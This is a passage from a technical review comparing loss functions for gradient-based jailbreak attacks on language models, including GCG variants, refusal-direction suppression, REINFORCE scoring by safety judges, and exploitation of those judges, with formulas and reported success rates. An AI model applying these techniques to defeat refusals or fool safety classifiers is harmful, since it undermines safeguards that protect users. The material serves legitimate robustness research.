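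The complete attack succeeded on more than 93% of AdvBench requests on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, and on 95% on Microsoft's Phi-3, with GPT-4o as the judge. A single prompt worked on at least 88% of new requests on Llama-2, Phi-3 and Vicuna. But Thompson and Sklar also let the search insert and delete tokens, used longer attacks and rewarded fluent text, so it is unclear from the headline results how much of the success came from imitation.

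Ben-Tov and Sharif provide better evidence on whether the source of the target text matters. In their controlled test, targets from a jailbroken copy of the model raised the suffixes' median universality by more than 50%, while changes to the loss brought no consistent gain.

### What a fixed target leaves out

Zhu and colleagues point out that their objective is a special case of imitation, in which the imitated model always gives the same opening. They see this as an advantage, because one string describes such a model completely and the loss needs no sampling. A model with many possible answers might need many samples to represent it. It might also behave in ways that no suffix could bring about in the attacked model, and then the loss would stop falling. The near-zero losses in their experiments show that a suffix can often make a single opening almost certain.

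Some of the computation that AdvPrefix avoids during the suffix search moves to the selection of openings, where it has to sample and judge continuations for every candidate. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this computational burden. But AdvPrefix does this only once for each model and request, not for every suffix that GCG tests, and later attacks can reuse the openings.

The objection to any fixed target is that it gives no credit for successful answers that begin differently. When Yang and colleagues tried ordinary GCG prompts on new models, the models often began harmful responses with words other than the target. Summing over four openings credits only a few of these answers. It clearly helped on only one model, perhaps because the uncredited answers seldom affect the search, or because four openings are far too few to represent them.

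The selected openings also rely on prefilling tests run before the attack exists. These tests seem good enough for choosing a target, but the search can still select suffixes that make the opening likely and spoil the rest of the answer. That may be why half the attacks on Gemma-2 failed.

An effective opening may also stop working once models are trained against it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that any training models had received against familiar openings did not protect them from new ones, and they suggest fine-tuning models on the selected openings, much as INSEP does with its own pool. A model that resists every opening in such a pool could still be vulnerable to others, so a tester who reuses an old list of targets may mistake the model's familiarity with the list for robustness.

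## Experiments that reshape the loss or add terms to it

An attacker can keep the target string and change how the loss scores it, or add terms for things that cross-entropy ignores. Most papers that propose such a change report higher success rates, but many also changed the search, the target or the prompt, which makes it hard to tell how much the new loss contributed.

### Target tokens that are already likely

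Averaging the loss over a long target can hide one hard token among many easy ones. Several alternative losses give the hard token more influence.

The *margin loss* adapts the function that worked best in Carlini and Wagner's study of image classifiers. It uses *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, define it for the target token $y^\star_i$ as

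$$m_i = \max\left(0,\; \max_{v \neq y^\star_i} z_i(v) - z_i(y^\star_i) + \kappa\right)$$

where $z_i(v)$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $i$, and $\kappa$ is the lead that the target token must have over its closest rival. Once it has that lead, its loss is zero and the search gains nothing by making it likelier.

A *clamped loss* has a similar effect but keeps cross-entropy. If $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy of the token at position $i$, the clamped version is $\max(\ell_i, c)$, so the token's loss stops falling at the floor $c$. *Mellowmax* has no cut-off, but gives the largest losses the most influence:

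$$\text{mellowmax}(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_H) = \frac{1}{\omega} \log\left(\frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} e^{\omega \ell_i}\right)$$

This is close to the ordinary average when the constant $\omega$ is near zero, and close to the largest single loss when $\omega$ is very large.

The next table shows these losses for the two 20-token cases from the earlier discussion of averages. The calculations use $\kappa = 0$, $c = 0.69$ and $\omega = 5$, and assume that "Sorry", the most likely alternative to the hard token, has a probability of 0.90.

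| Loss | One token at 0.05, 19 at 0.99 | All 20 tokens at about 0.85 | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cross-entropy | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average margin loss | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Average clamped loss | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mellowmax | 2.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

Unlike average cross-entropy, the other losses distinguish the two cases. In the second case, the greedy response already begins with the target, and the margin and clamped losses have reached their minimum. This suits an evaluation that uses greedy responses. If the evaluation samples responses, few of them will still begin with the target, and neither loss would fall further if more did. None of these losses measures what the model writes after the target.

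The margin loss has performed poorly when tested alone. *PAL* (2024) used it in place of cross-entropy in GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B, and success fell from 56% to 34%. With twice as many steps, cross-entropy reached 56% and the margin loss 50%, so the margin loss may mainly have slowed the search. The paper's full attack, GCG++, reached 80% with the original number of steps, but it also swaps several tokens at once and matches the target's formatting to the model. Removing the multi-token swaps lowered success by 20 points, and removing the formatting change lowered it by 16.

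Mellowmax outperformed cross-entropy in an informal 2023 test, in which researchers used GCG to try to make a model print 80 exact strings. They tried four starting points for each string and tightly limited the number of steps. Fewer than one run in eight succeeded with cross-entropy, compared with more than one in five with mellowmax. The two sets of runs differed only in the loss, but the model had already had some training against GCG with cross-entropy, so any unfamiliar loss might have helped. Success also meant printing the exact string, so the test measured how well the search could force an opening and did not check whether harmful output followed.

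### Refusals that survive the search

Because refusals vary much less than harmful answers, they may be easier to describe in a loss. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, therefore add a penalty for refusal phrases to the target loss. In simplified form, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(s) - \alpha \sum_{r \in R} \sum_{i} \log\left(1 - p_i(r)\right)$$

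where $R$ is a list of refusal phrases, $p_i(r)$ is the probability that phrase $r$ appears at position $i$ of the response, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. If a refusal has a probability of 0.9, it adds 2.30 to the sum, and if its probability is 0.01, it adds 0.01. A simpler penalty, $\log p_i(r)$, would fall without limit as the refusal became rarer. The search could then keep improving the total by making an already rare refusal rarer still, while neglecting the target.

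Zhou and colleagues also give the early target tokens more weight, up to twice as much as the last ones. The formula in the paper multiplies each token's probability by its weight before taking the logarithm. This only adds a constant to the loss, so it can't change which suffix is best. They presumably meant to multiply each token's loss by its weight, which would have an effect.

With GCG's search unchanged, the new loss clearly beat the standard one on Llama-2, as measured by both refusal matching and HarmBench's classifier. On Vicuna and Mistral, both losses came close to 100% attack success. The gain on Llama-2 therefore comes from the loss, but not necessarily from the refusal penalty. Zhou and colleagues also varied the penalty's weight and tried removing the penalty. They report that their loss beat GCG at every setting, which suggests that the token weights account for some of the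 improvement.

Refusal matching also favours this kind of loss, because the loss penalises the same sort of phrases that refusal matching checks for. On 300 responses that Zhou and colleagues labelled by hand, refusal matching was correct on 74% and HarmBench's classifier on 80%. The agreement between the two judges on Llama-2 is therefore more convincing than the refusal-matching result alone.

The two-stage loss in *TAO-Attack* penalises refusals that come after the target opening. Its first stage uses

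$$\mathcal{L}_1(s) = -\log p(y^\star \mid x \oplus s) + \alpha \log p(r \mid x \oplus s \oplus y^\star)$$

where $r$ is a refusal that the model gave to the same request with a random suffix. The added term falls as this refusal becomes less likely to follow the opening. Unlike target-string cross-entropy, it therefore acts on what follows the opening. The search collects several refusals and works against them one at a time.

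When the response begins with the target, the second stage replaces $r$ with $c$, the text that the model currently writes next:

$$\mathcal{L}_2(s) = -\log p(y^\star \mid x \oplus s) + \beta \log p(c \mid x \oplus s \oplus y^\star)$$

The penalty is meant to move the search away from answers that only look harmful. In the cooking example, the model might write "Sure, here is how to boil an egg" and then explain how to peel one. The penalty would make that continuation less likely, in the hope of getting a real recipe instead. But the formula doesn't depend on whether $c$ is harmful, so the penalty makes sense only while the attack is still failing. If refusals return for several steps in a row, the search goes back to the first stage.

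Both penalties apply to one exact text at a time, although the model could refuse or evade using different words. They also use the plain logarithm that Zhou and colleagues avoided, so the loss keeps falling as an already unlikely text becomes less likely.

The paper tested the parts of the attack on Llama-2. Its new search rule selects swaps first by how closely they follow the direction suggested by the gradient, then by how large a change they make. The "harmful clause" in the table is the one Jia and colleagues added to the target, in which the model calls its own output harmful.

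| Loss | Target | Search rule | ASR | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | With harmful clause | GCG | 55% | 702 |
| Standard | With harmful clause | New | 65% | 620 |
| First stage only | Without harmful clause | New | 100% | 261 |
| Both stages | Without harmful clause | New | 100% | 243 |

The largest improvement came with the first-stage loss, but the attack also dropped the harmful clause at that point, and the clause may have been making the attack less effective. GCG with the clause reached only 55% here, far below the 82% in Jia and colleagues' test. No version combines the new loss with GCG's search rule, so the test doesn't show whether the loss would work as well without the new search.

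The benefit of the second stage is even less certain. Success was already at 100%, so the test couldn't show whether the extra penalty turns empty answers into harmful ones. The second stage reduced the average number of steps by 18, but each of its steps took 7.1 seconds, compared with 6.1 in the first stage. The full attack would have taken longer if more than about 45% of its steps were in the second stage.

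The complete attack appears to be strong. When neither attack started with a suffix from an easier request, it succeeded on 92% of requests on Llama-2, compared with 68% for I-GCG, and took about half as many steps. People confirmed the successes after two automated checks, so empty answers are unlikely to explain the difference.

### Signals from inside the model

The losses so far use only the model's output probabilities. An attacker with the weights can also measure what happens inside the model and add that to the loss. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, reward suffixes that receive more attention as the model produces the target. They define

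$$\mathcal{L}(s) = w_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(s) - w_a\, a(s)$$

where $a(s)$ is the average attention that the target tokens give to the suffix tokens in the model's last layer, and $w_t$ and $w_a$ are weights.

During GCG attacks on Llama-2, attention to the suffix increased along with the success rate. This is weak evidence that the attention causes the success, because many quantities change together as a search proceeds. The main experiment tests this more directly by adding the attention term to GCG and keeping the search settings the same. The table shows the results on 100 requests per model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

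| Model | GCG | With attention term |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48% | 58% |
| Llama-2-13B | 47% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% | 45% |
| Gemma-2B | 73% | 81% |
| Gemma-7B | 63% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 95% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 83% | 89% |
| Average | 64.3% | 70.6% |

Several of these gains are small enough that each could be chance, but all seven models showed one. On the two Gemma models, the average gap between the success rates given by refusal matching and by GPT-4 also shrank, from 23.5 to 15.5 points. This suggests that the attention term both prevented refusals and made the resulting answers more likely to address the request.

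The term also helped suffixes work on new requests. When Wang and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests, adding the term raised average success on 100 others from 80.3% to 91.7%. Transfer to commercial models improved much less, from 42.7% to 45.5%, and the attack almost always failed, with or without the term, on the newest models they tried, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Attention would be a poor objective by itself, because a model that attends too little to the request may write something unrelated. Wang and colleagues rely on the target loss to prevent this, since the target restates the request.

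Other attacks try to suppress the model's internal signal for refusal. They build on earlier research that averaged the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer, separately for harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a *refusal direction*. A model tends to refuse when its activations have a large component in this direction, and removing that component largely stops it from refusing. An attacker who can change only the prompt can't remove the component directly, but can search for a suffix that makes it smaller.

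Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, add this aim to the target loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -(1 - \beta) \log p(y \mid x \oplus s) + \beta \sum_{h} (\hat{r} \cdot h)^2$$

Here $h$ runs over the activations at the last input token, $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction, and $\beta$ balances the two terms. The target $y$ is also new, and is the answer the attacked model gives when the researchers remove the refusal direction from its activations.

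They developed this loss after finding that GCG's suffixes often worked better on other requests than on their own. On Llama-2, suffixes succeeded 34% of the time on the request they were fitted to, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of requests. Much of that gap comes from picking the best of 50 suffixes, but even a suffix chosen at random did better on average than the one fitted to the request. If a low loss on a request reliably meant success on it, the request's own suffix should have done better. The researchers suggest that the standard loss leads searches to poor solutions, though they also found large differences between repeated runs.

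GCG's search with the new loss succeeded on 58% of requests on Llama-3, compared with 2% for standard GCG. Most of the gain seems to come from the refusal term, because the attack reached 50% even with the standard "Sure, here is" target. Llama Guard 2 judged the responses by whether they were unsafe, which is a less demanding standard than whether they answered the request completely and faithfully.

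The new loss also improved transfer from Llama-3 to some other models. With the mutation-based AutoDAN search, attack success rose from 56% to 76% on GPT-4o and from 14% to 52% on GPT-4, but fell from 70% to 56% on a Mistral model with circuit breaking. These comparisons change the target as well as adding the refusal term, so they don't isolate the effect of either change.

Cakar and colleagues removed the target string from the loss altogether. Each of their losses measures only how strongly the activations point in the refusal direction, either at one position in one layer, across a whole layer, or throughout the model. They used GCG's search with each loss to find a universal suffix for Llama-2, and scored the responses with several judges.

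| Attack | ASR by refusal matching | ASR by HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% |
| GCG with standard loss | 76% | 0% |
| Refusal direction, one layer and position | 84% | 4% |
| Refusal direction, all layers and positions | 91% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed from activations | 98% | 62% |

Suppressing the refusal direction everywhere looks like the best suffix attack when judged by refusal matching, but it almost never worked according to HarmBench's classifier. The last row shows that Llama-2 gives harmful answers when researchers remove the direction itself, so the suffixes either failed to suppress it enough or prevented a useful answer in some other way. The searches were also short, which may be why standard GCG failed completely.

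Huang and colleagues may have got much better results because they kept the target term, but the two studies also differ in the model, the judge and whether each suffix had to work on many requests. Even the same baseline, standard GCG, succeeded on 2% of requests on Llama-3-8B in Huang and colleagues' tests and 42% in Wang and colleagues', so success rates from different papers are weak evidence of which loss is better. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared several losses in one set-up, the margin loss and an attention term did slightly worse than plain cross-entropy, and a refusal-direction term did slightly better.

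### Requests that already succeed

A search for a universal suffix usually minimises the average loss over several requests, which can hide a hard request just as a token average hides a hard token. Suppose the search uses ten requests and the model answers any request whose loss is below 2.5. Nine have a loss of 0.5, so the model already answers them, and the tenth has a loss of 6. One new suffix would lower the nine losses to zero and leave the tenth at 6, for an average of 0.60. Another would leave the nine at 0.5 and lower the tenth to 2, for an average of 0.65. A search that minimises the average would choose the first suffix, although only the second gets the model to answer the tenth request.

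The method that Xiao and colleagues propose in response, BOSS, measures the average loss over only the hardest requests:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tail}}(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}(s)|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}(s)} \ell(x, s)$$

where $\ell(x, s)$ is the target loss on request $x$, and $\mathcal{H}(s)$ contains a fixed share of the requests, those with the highest losses under suffix $s$. In the example, if $\mathcal{H}(s)$ contained just one request, this loss would be 6 for the first suffix and 2 for the second.

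BOSS runs many short searches, continues the most promising ones, and then picks a final suffix. For both choices, it first discards suffixes that bring the loss below a threshold on too few requests. It then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of the ordinary average and the tail loss, with more weight on the ordinary average. The next table shows the results on Llama-2 when Xiao and colleagues used this rule for only one choice and selected by lowest average loss for the other. GJO is Yang and colleagues' attack, which states the opening in the prompt and shortens the loss.

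| Base attack | Original attack | New rule picks searches to continue | New rule picks final suffix | New rule for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 55.0% | 65.2% | 78.7% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 66.8% |
| GJO | 64.3% | 76.8% | 62.8% | 82.7% |

The second and fourth columns of results give the clearest comparison, because the search procedure is the same and only the choice of final suffix differs. Choosing the suffix by the new rule instead of by lowest average loss raised success by 23.7 points for GCG, 15.0 for I-GCG and 5.9 for GJO. The suffix with the lowest average loss was therefore often not the best one available.

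It is less clear that the tail loss caused the gain. No version uses it without the threshold test, which could account for much of the gain by itself. No version runs the many short searches but makes both choices by average loss either, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the whole selection rule and how much from the broader search. In another test with a fixed total number of updates, starting several searches generally gave better transfer than starting one, which suggests that the broader search helped too.

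Within each short search, BOSS still chooses token swaps by their average loss, so it can keep optimising for requests that already succeed, as ordinary GCG does. The experiments support changing how finished suffixes are selected, but don't test whether minimising the tail loss at every search step would work better.

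## Experiments that optimise a judge's score

All of these losses guide the search with a proxy for harm, such as an opening, a refusal phrase or a pattern of activations. A search could instead let the model respond, have a judge score the responses, and favour prompts whose responses score higher. Geisler and colleagues argue that attacks should work this way because it removes the need to guess how a harmful answer will begin. They expect guessing to become harder as models improve, since people may struggle even to evaluate the answers of a sufficiently capable model. The same search could also test for other failures, for example by using a judge of factual accuracy to find prompts that produce false statements.

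### The REINFORCE objective

The goal is the expected judge score from the theory above, $\mathbb{E}[J(x, R)]$. A judge's verdict on generated text has no useful gradient, but REINFORCE, a 1992 method from reinforcement learning, doesn't need one. It uses the identity

$$\nabla_s\, \mathbb{E}\left[J(x, R)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[J(x, R)\, \nabla_s \log p(R \mid x \oplus s)\right]$$

where $\nabla_s$ is the gradient with respect to the suffix, treated as continuous in the same way as in GCG. On the right, the judge's score is just a number that multiplies the gradient of a log-probability. Once the model has produced a response, the program can compute the log-probability of that text as it would for a target string. Each sampled response therefore serves as a temporary target, and its score determines how much it counts.

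A few samples give a noisy estimate. To reduce the noise, Geisler and colleagues compare each response's score with the average score of the others. With $K$ responses $R_1, \dots, R_K$ and scores $J_1, \dots, J_K$, the *leave-one-out* loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[J_i - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} J_j\right] \log p(R_i \mid x \oplus s)$$

The term in brackets is the weight of response $i$. Lowering the loss makes responses with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. The table gives invented scores for three responses from the model that declines cooking questions.

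| Response | Judge's score | Average of the others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with cooking" | 0.0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| "Heat the egg in water for a while" | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| "Place the egg in cold water", then full instructions | 0.9 | 0.15 | +0.75 |

The search would mainly make the full instructions more likely and the refusal less likely. It would also make the vague answer slightly less likely, even though that answer is better than a refusal, because the model has already produced a much better one. At the next step, the model responds to the new prompt and the program computes new weights.

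If all the responses had the same score, every weight would be zero and the search would have no direction. Geisler and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the comparison, so that the search makes the responses less likely when all of them are harmless and more likely when all of them are harmful.

If the only response is the target string $y^\star$, with its score fixed at 1, there is no other response to compare it with and its weight is 1. The loss then reduces to target-string cross-entropy, $-\log p(y^\star \mid x \oplus s)$, and does not depend on the responses the model generates.

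### Expected harm as a choice of targets

The connection also runs the other way. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, divide the REINFORCE identity by the expected score and obtain

$$\nabla_s \log \mathbb{E}\left[J(x, R)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \pi}\left[\nabla_s \log p(R \mid x \oplus s)\right], \qquad \pi(R) = \frac{p(R \mid x \oplus s)\, J(x, R)}{\mathbb{E}\left[J(x, R)\right]}$$

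The distribution $\pi$ is the model's distribution over responses, reweighted by how harmful they are. At any prompt, raising the expected harm is therefore the same as raising the likelihood of targets drawn from $\pi$. Suppose the cooking model refuses 97% of the time, gives instructions beginning "Place the egg" 2% of the time, and gives ones beginning "Boil some water" 1% of the time. If the judge gives both kinds of instructions the maximum score, $\pi$ assigns them probabilities of two thirds and one third. Instructions beginning "Sure, here" would have almost no weight, because this model almost never writes them.

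By this account, the standard loss uses the right kind of gradient but the wrong targets. AdvPrefix gets closer to $\pi$ by choosing openings that are likely and that often lead to harmful responses. Xiu and colleagues' attack gets closer still by taking new targets from the model's own responses in every round. New targets are necessary because $\pi$ changes with the prompt.

Sampling from $\pi$ is difficult when harm is rare. At the start of a search, nearly every response from an aligned model scores close to zero, so the REINFORCE gradient contains almost no information. Xu and colleagues don't solve this exactly either. Their attack, OPUR, targets *agents*, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. It inserts the name of the attacker's chosen tool into several of the agent's own sampled outputs, then makes that name more likely there. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful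 tasks for agents, OPUR succeeded 75.0% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 points more than the strongest earlier attack in the comparison. Since the tool's name is a fixed string, this result is stronger evidence for placing targets in text that the model already tends to write than for optimising harm directly.

### Which responses the search uses

Geisler and colleagues deal with the shortage of harmful samples by choosing most of the responses themselves. Each step uses up to four:

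- a starting response, normally the standard target string, which the model may extend
- one response sampled at random
- the greedy response
- the most likely harmful response found so far, once there is one

The starting response scores at least 0.5 whatever the judge's verdict, so the search has a target before the model produces any harmful response. The attack therefore begins much like ordinary GCG, then uses the model's own harmful responses as targets when it finds them.

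The judge rarely gave a score between 0 and 1, so the program scores the beginnings of responses as well as the full text. If two responses share their first words, those words receive the higher of the two scores. This keeps a response that starts with useful instructions but later refuses from making the useful words less likely.

These changes make the loss a biased estimate of expected harm. It is also not strictly consistent between steps, because the responses it averages keep changing. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the loss still correlated well with the attack's progress. They added the responses one at a time on Llama 3 to see which ones mattered.

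| Responses used | ASR |
|---|---|
| Standard target only (ordinary GCG) | 35% |
| Random response added | 36% |
| Target extended with the model's own continuation | 34% |
| Most likely harmful response added | 56% |
| Greedy response added | 73% |

Judging one random response made no difference, although this is the part closest to the theory. The attack improved when it could reuse a harmful response as a target, and improved again when it included the greedy response. The evaluation scores only the greedy response, so the last gain may partly come from optimising the same response that is scored. Geisler and colleagues ran their ablations on 50 requests, but the first and last figures in the table match their results for all 200, so small differences mean little.

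### Results with two search methods

The main experiments used 200 HarmBench requests, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge. Geisler and colleagues tried the new objective with GCG and with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which treats each position in the suffix as an adjustable blend of tokens. PGD changes all positions at once and then converts the blends back into actual tokens.

| Model | GCG, standard target | GCG, judge's score | PGD, standard target | PGD, judge's score |
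|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

Success rose in every comparison, and with GCG it more than doubled on Llama 3. Some successful responses began with a refusal and gave the harmful answer later, which a loss on an affirmative opening does not reward.

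PGD gained only five points on Llama 2. The search failed to raise its own objective, as only 26% of its attacks succeeded even by the standard of the judge that guided it. The small gain therefore doesn't seem to come from attacks that scored well without causing real harm. GCG did much better on the same model, so a better objective helps only if the search can raise it.

### The circuit-breaker result

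In their abstract, Geisler and colleagues report that attack success on Llama 3 with circuit breaking rose from 2% to 50%, but the two figures cover different requests. Over the full set, the new objective reached 23% when it started from the standard target. For the 50% figure, the researchers started each search from a harmful response already obtained from the undefended Llama 3, so they could include only requests on which that model had failed. If these were the 73% of requests on which the new objective broke the undefended model, 50% of them is about 36% of all requests.

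A comparison with AdvPrefix targets is more informative because it changes the objective but keeps the same target text, and it has no such restriction on the requests.

| Model | Cross-entropy, standard target | Cross-entropy, AdvPrefix target | Judge's score, starting from standard target | Judge's score, starting from AdvPrefix target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 70% | 73% | 81% |
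| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 2% | 14% | 23% | 48% |

On the undefended model, a better target raised the success of cross-entropy almost as much as the new objective did. Cross-entropy worked well there with a well-chosen opening, so the standard target was a large part of the problem. On the defended model, the better target helped much less, and the new objective beat cross-entropy by 34 points with the same openings. This makes sense because circuit breaking acts on harmful content as it appears, so an attack can make an opening likely and still fail afterwards.

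These success rates may be too high. Geisler and colleagues note that the defended model often began to stutter late in its responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which didn't test this defence, warns that such garbled text may make judges less reliable. The classifier can count an answer as a successful attack because it begins harmfully, even if it breaks down before it becomes useful.

### Choosing candidates and following gradients

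GCG uses its loss twice at each step, first to shortlist token swaps and then to choose which one to keep. Geisler and colleagues separated the two uses on Llama 3. They shortlisted swaps either at random, using the gradient of the standard loss, or using the gradient of the new loss, and combined each method with selection by either loss.

The loss used to select among candidates mattered more than the gradient used to shortlist them. When the new loss was used for selection, the old gradient produced a good enough shortlist. Even random swaps beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when selected with the new loss, although they did worse than swaps suggested by either gradient. The new gradient also helped when the old loss was used for selection. Geisler and colleagues suggest that the source of the shortlist matters little because GCG tests so many varied candidates at each step.

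The standard loss thus seems useful for generating reasonable candidate changes, but choosing among them by that loss often means keeping the wrong one. Xiao's TACS and the BOSS method of Xiao and colleagues support this, since both raised success by changing how GCG selects candidates or finished suffixes.

The new selection rule still relies on cross-entropy. For each candidate swap, the program computes how much the swap would change the probabilities of the responses already generated and scored in the current step, because generating and judging new responses for every candidate would be far too slow. The rule's advantage comes from which texts it measures and from the positive and negative weights it gives them.

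In one randomly chosen attack on Llama 3, the random response at the seventh step was harmful, and the search began using it as a target. By the seventeenth step, the greedy response was harmful too, and after that random responses also became more harmful. The loss on the standard target fell during the early steps but rose again once the greedy response was harmful, and the target string never had to become very likely. A search guided by target-string cross-entropy would have ranked the later prompts as worse. This single trace shows that loss and success can move in opposite directions during a real search, but not how often they do.

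### Changing the response before the prompt

Another way to use a judge is to treat the response as continuous, so that gradients can pass through the judge. Huang and colleagues do this in *NonTextual Target Attack*. Their method, called the Untargeted Jailbreak Attack in an earlier version of the paper, alternates between two approximate problems.

It first looks for a more harmful response. The program represents the model's current response by a set of scores for every possible token at each position, written $z_0$, and searches for a changed set $z$ that minimises

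$$-\log S(z) + \lambda\, d(z, z_0)$$

where $S(z)$ is the judge's probability that the response is unsafe, $d$ is the penalty for straying from the current response in meaning, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The program then adjusts the suffix so that the attacked model's output moves towards the changed response. The judge and the attacked model usually divide text into tokens differently, so the program translates the change from one vocabulary to the other. It then generates a new response and repeats both steps. Each round of the search still aims for one particular response, although no person writes a target string.

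The earlier version reports a success rate of 71.9% on AdvBench within 100 steps, averaged over six models and two judges. GPTFuzzer, the judge that guided the search, counted 80.7% of attacks as successful, while HarmBench's classifier counted 63.2%. PAP, which uses another language model to rewrite requests as plausible scenarios, scored only 24.5% with GPTFuzzer but 63.7% with HarmBench's classifier, so the attack did no better than PAP on the second judge. GPTFuzzer also takes only the response as input, so unsafe text unrelated to the request can count as a success.

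The current version reports 96.8% on AdvBench, again within 100 steps. It uses a different set of models and newer safety classifiers to guide the search, so the rise from 71.9% doesn't measure an improvement in the method alone.

### What a budget of 100 steps does to the baselines

Huang and colleagues also limited the competing white-box attacks to 100 steps, which penalises objectives that are slow to lower but work well given more steps. In the earlier version, AdvPrefix's success rate on Llama 3 was 40% when judged by GPTFuzzer and 15% when judged by HarmBench's classifier. Its developers measured about 70% on that model with longer searches, as did Geisler and colleagues. I-GCG scored 23% and 11% with the same two judges. Huang and colleagues attribute its low scores to its long target, which is harder to reach in so few steps. When Jia and colleagues tested that target without I-GCG's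 faster search, it took an average of 955 steps on Llama 2 but succeeded more often than the standard target.

Steps are also a poor measure of effort, because some methods do much more work per step. The table gives total running times on Llama-3.1, along with success averaged over the two judges.

| Attack | Running time | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42.8 hours | 46.5% |
| AdvPrefix | 45.6 hours | 32.0% |
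| I-GCG | 2.5 hours | 18.0% |
| Untargeted Jailbreak Attack | 6.1 hours | 83.0% |

GCG and AdvPrefix already ran about seven times as long as the new attack, so the limit was not unfair to them in terms of time. I-GCG, however, could have taken more than twice as many steps in the time the new attack used. The results show that the new attack is fast, but not that it would still win if every attack ran until it stopped improving.

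Huang and colleagues isolated the objective better in a further test, which kept the method for adjusting the suffix but replaced the changed response with a fixed opening that began with "Sure". Average success across four models and both judges fell from 69.6% to 55.0%. The size of the drop is uncertain because some figures conflict with the main results. For the complete attack on Llama-3.1, the HarmBench success rate is 47% in this test and 80% in the main table.

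### Using the model's own comparisons

A search can also work without numerical probabilities. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaced log-probabilities with the attacked model's comparisons between prompts. On 50 harmful requests, success on GPT-4.1 mini was 98% with comparisons and 56% with log-probabilities. Both methods reached 100% on the three other models that allowed both. The comparison method failed on GPT-4o mini, which refused to make the comparisons.

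Zhang and colleagues suggest that optimising directly for a word such as "Sure" may trigger a model's defences, but the evidence is thin because they found a difference on only one model. The comparisons also concerned how the model would begin its response, such as with compliance or a refusal, rather than how harmful the full answer would be. The result therefore suggests that a rough signal can guide a search as well as exact probabilities can, but it doesn't show whether optimising for a harmful answer works better than optimising for a compliant opening.

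### When the search exploits the judge

A prompt can raise a judge's score by eliciting text that is more harmful or text that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. The search can't distinguish the two. In the cooking example, it might find a prompt that makes the model write a numbered list with the right headings but no cooking times. If the judge accepts the list, the search will make such lists more likely.

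Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* that optimised text, combined with long suffixes, can substantially inflate the scores that language models give as judges. Geisler and colleagues block the most direct version of this manipulation by showing the judge only the original request and the response, without the adversarial suffix. But the suffix can still lead the target model to write a response that the judge misclassifies.

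Their GCG results can't show how often this happened, because the same HarmBench classifier guided the search and graded the final responses. The only difference was that it graded longer responses. For PGD, a smaller HarmBench classifier guided the search and the usual one graded the final responses. The table averages their results over the five models.

| Objective | Judge used in the search | Grading judge, same length | Grading judge, longer responses |
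|---|---|---|---|
| Standard target | 56.2% | 53.2% | 54.2% |
| Judge's score | 74.4% | 61.8% | 70.2% |

The two classifiers gave similar rates with the standard target, which uses no judge, but differed by 12.6 points with the new objective on responses of the same length. The gain over the standard target was 18.2 points by the judge used in the search but only 8.6 by the other, as one would expect if part of the gain came from exploiting that judge. On longer responses the gain was 16.0 points, so most of it remained. The two classifiers come from the same benchmark, though, so comparing them would not reveal an error that both make.

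Huang and colleagues ran a similar check on two models and two sets of requests, replacing GPTFuzzer with Llama Guard 3 as the judge that guides the search. The average success rate measured by GPTFuzzer fell from 71.8% to 51.5%, while the rate measured by HarmBench's classifier, which had guided neither search, barely changed, from 70.5% to 68.0%. They conclude that the attack doesn't depend on a particular judge, and the HarmBench figures support this. But the GPTFuzzer figures suggest that using the same judge to guide the search and measure success added about 20 points to the reported rate.

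*A Coin Flip for Safety* classes GCG with the REINFORCE objective as "explicit judge hacking", but stresses that the method's designers did not intend it to exploit judges. JailJudge did slightly worse than chance on this GCG variant. People labelled only responses that another judge had flagged, so their labels show that high scores on such responses are unreliable, but not how much of the REINFORCE objective's gain is false.

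Geisler and colleagues reply that they saw no systematic problem in randomly chosen examples, and that the attack should improve as judges do. Better judges would leave the search fewer errors to exploit. Until then, testers can at least grade the responses with a judge that the search didn't use, and have people check a sample of the successes.

### The cost of judging responses

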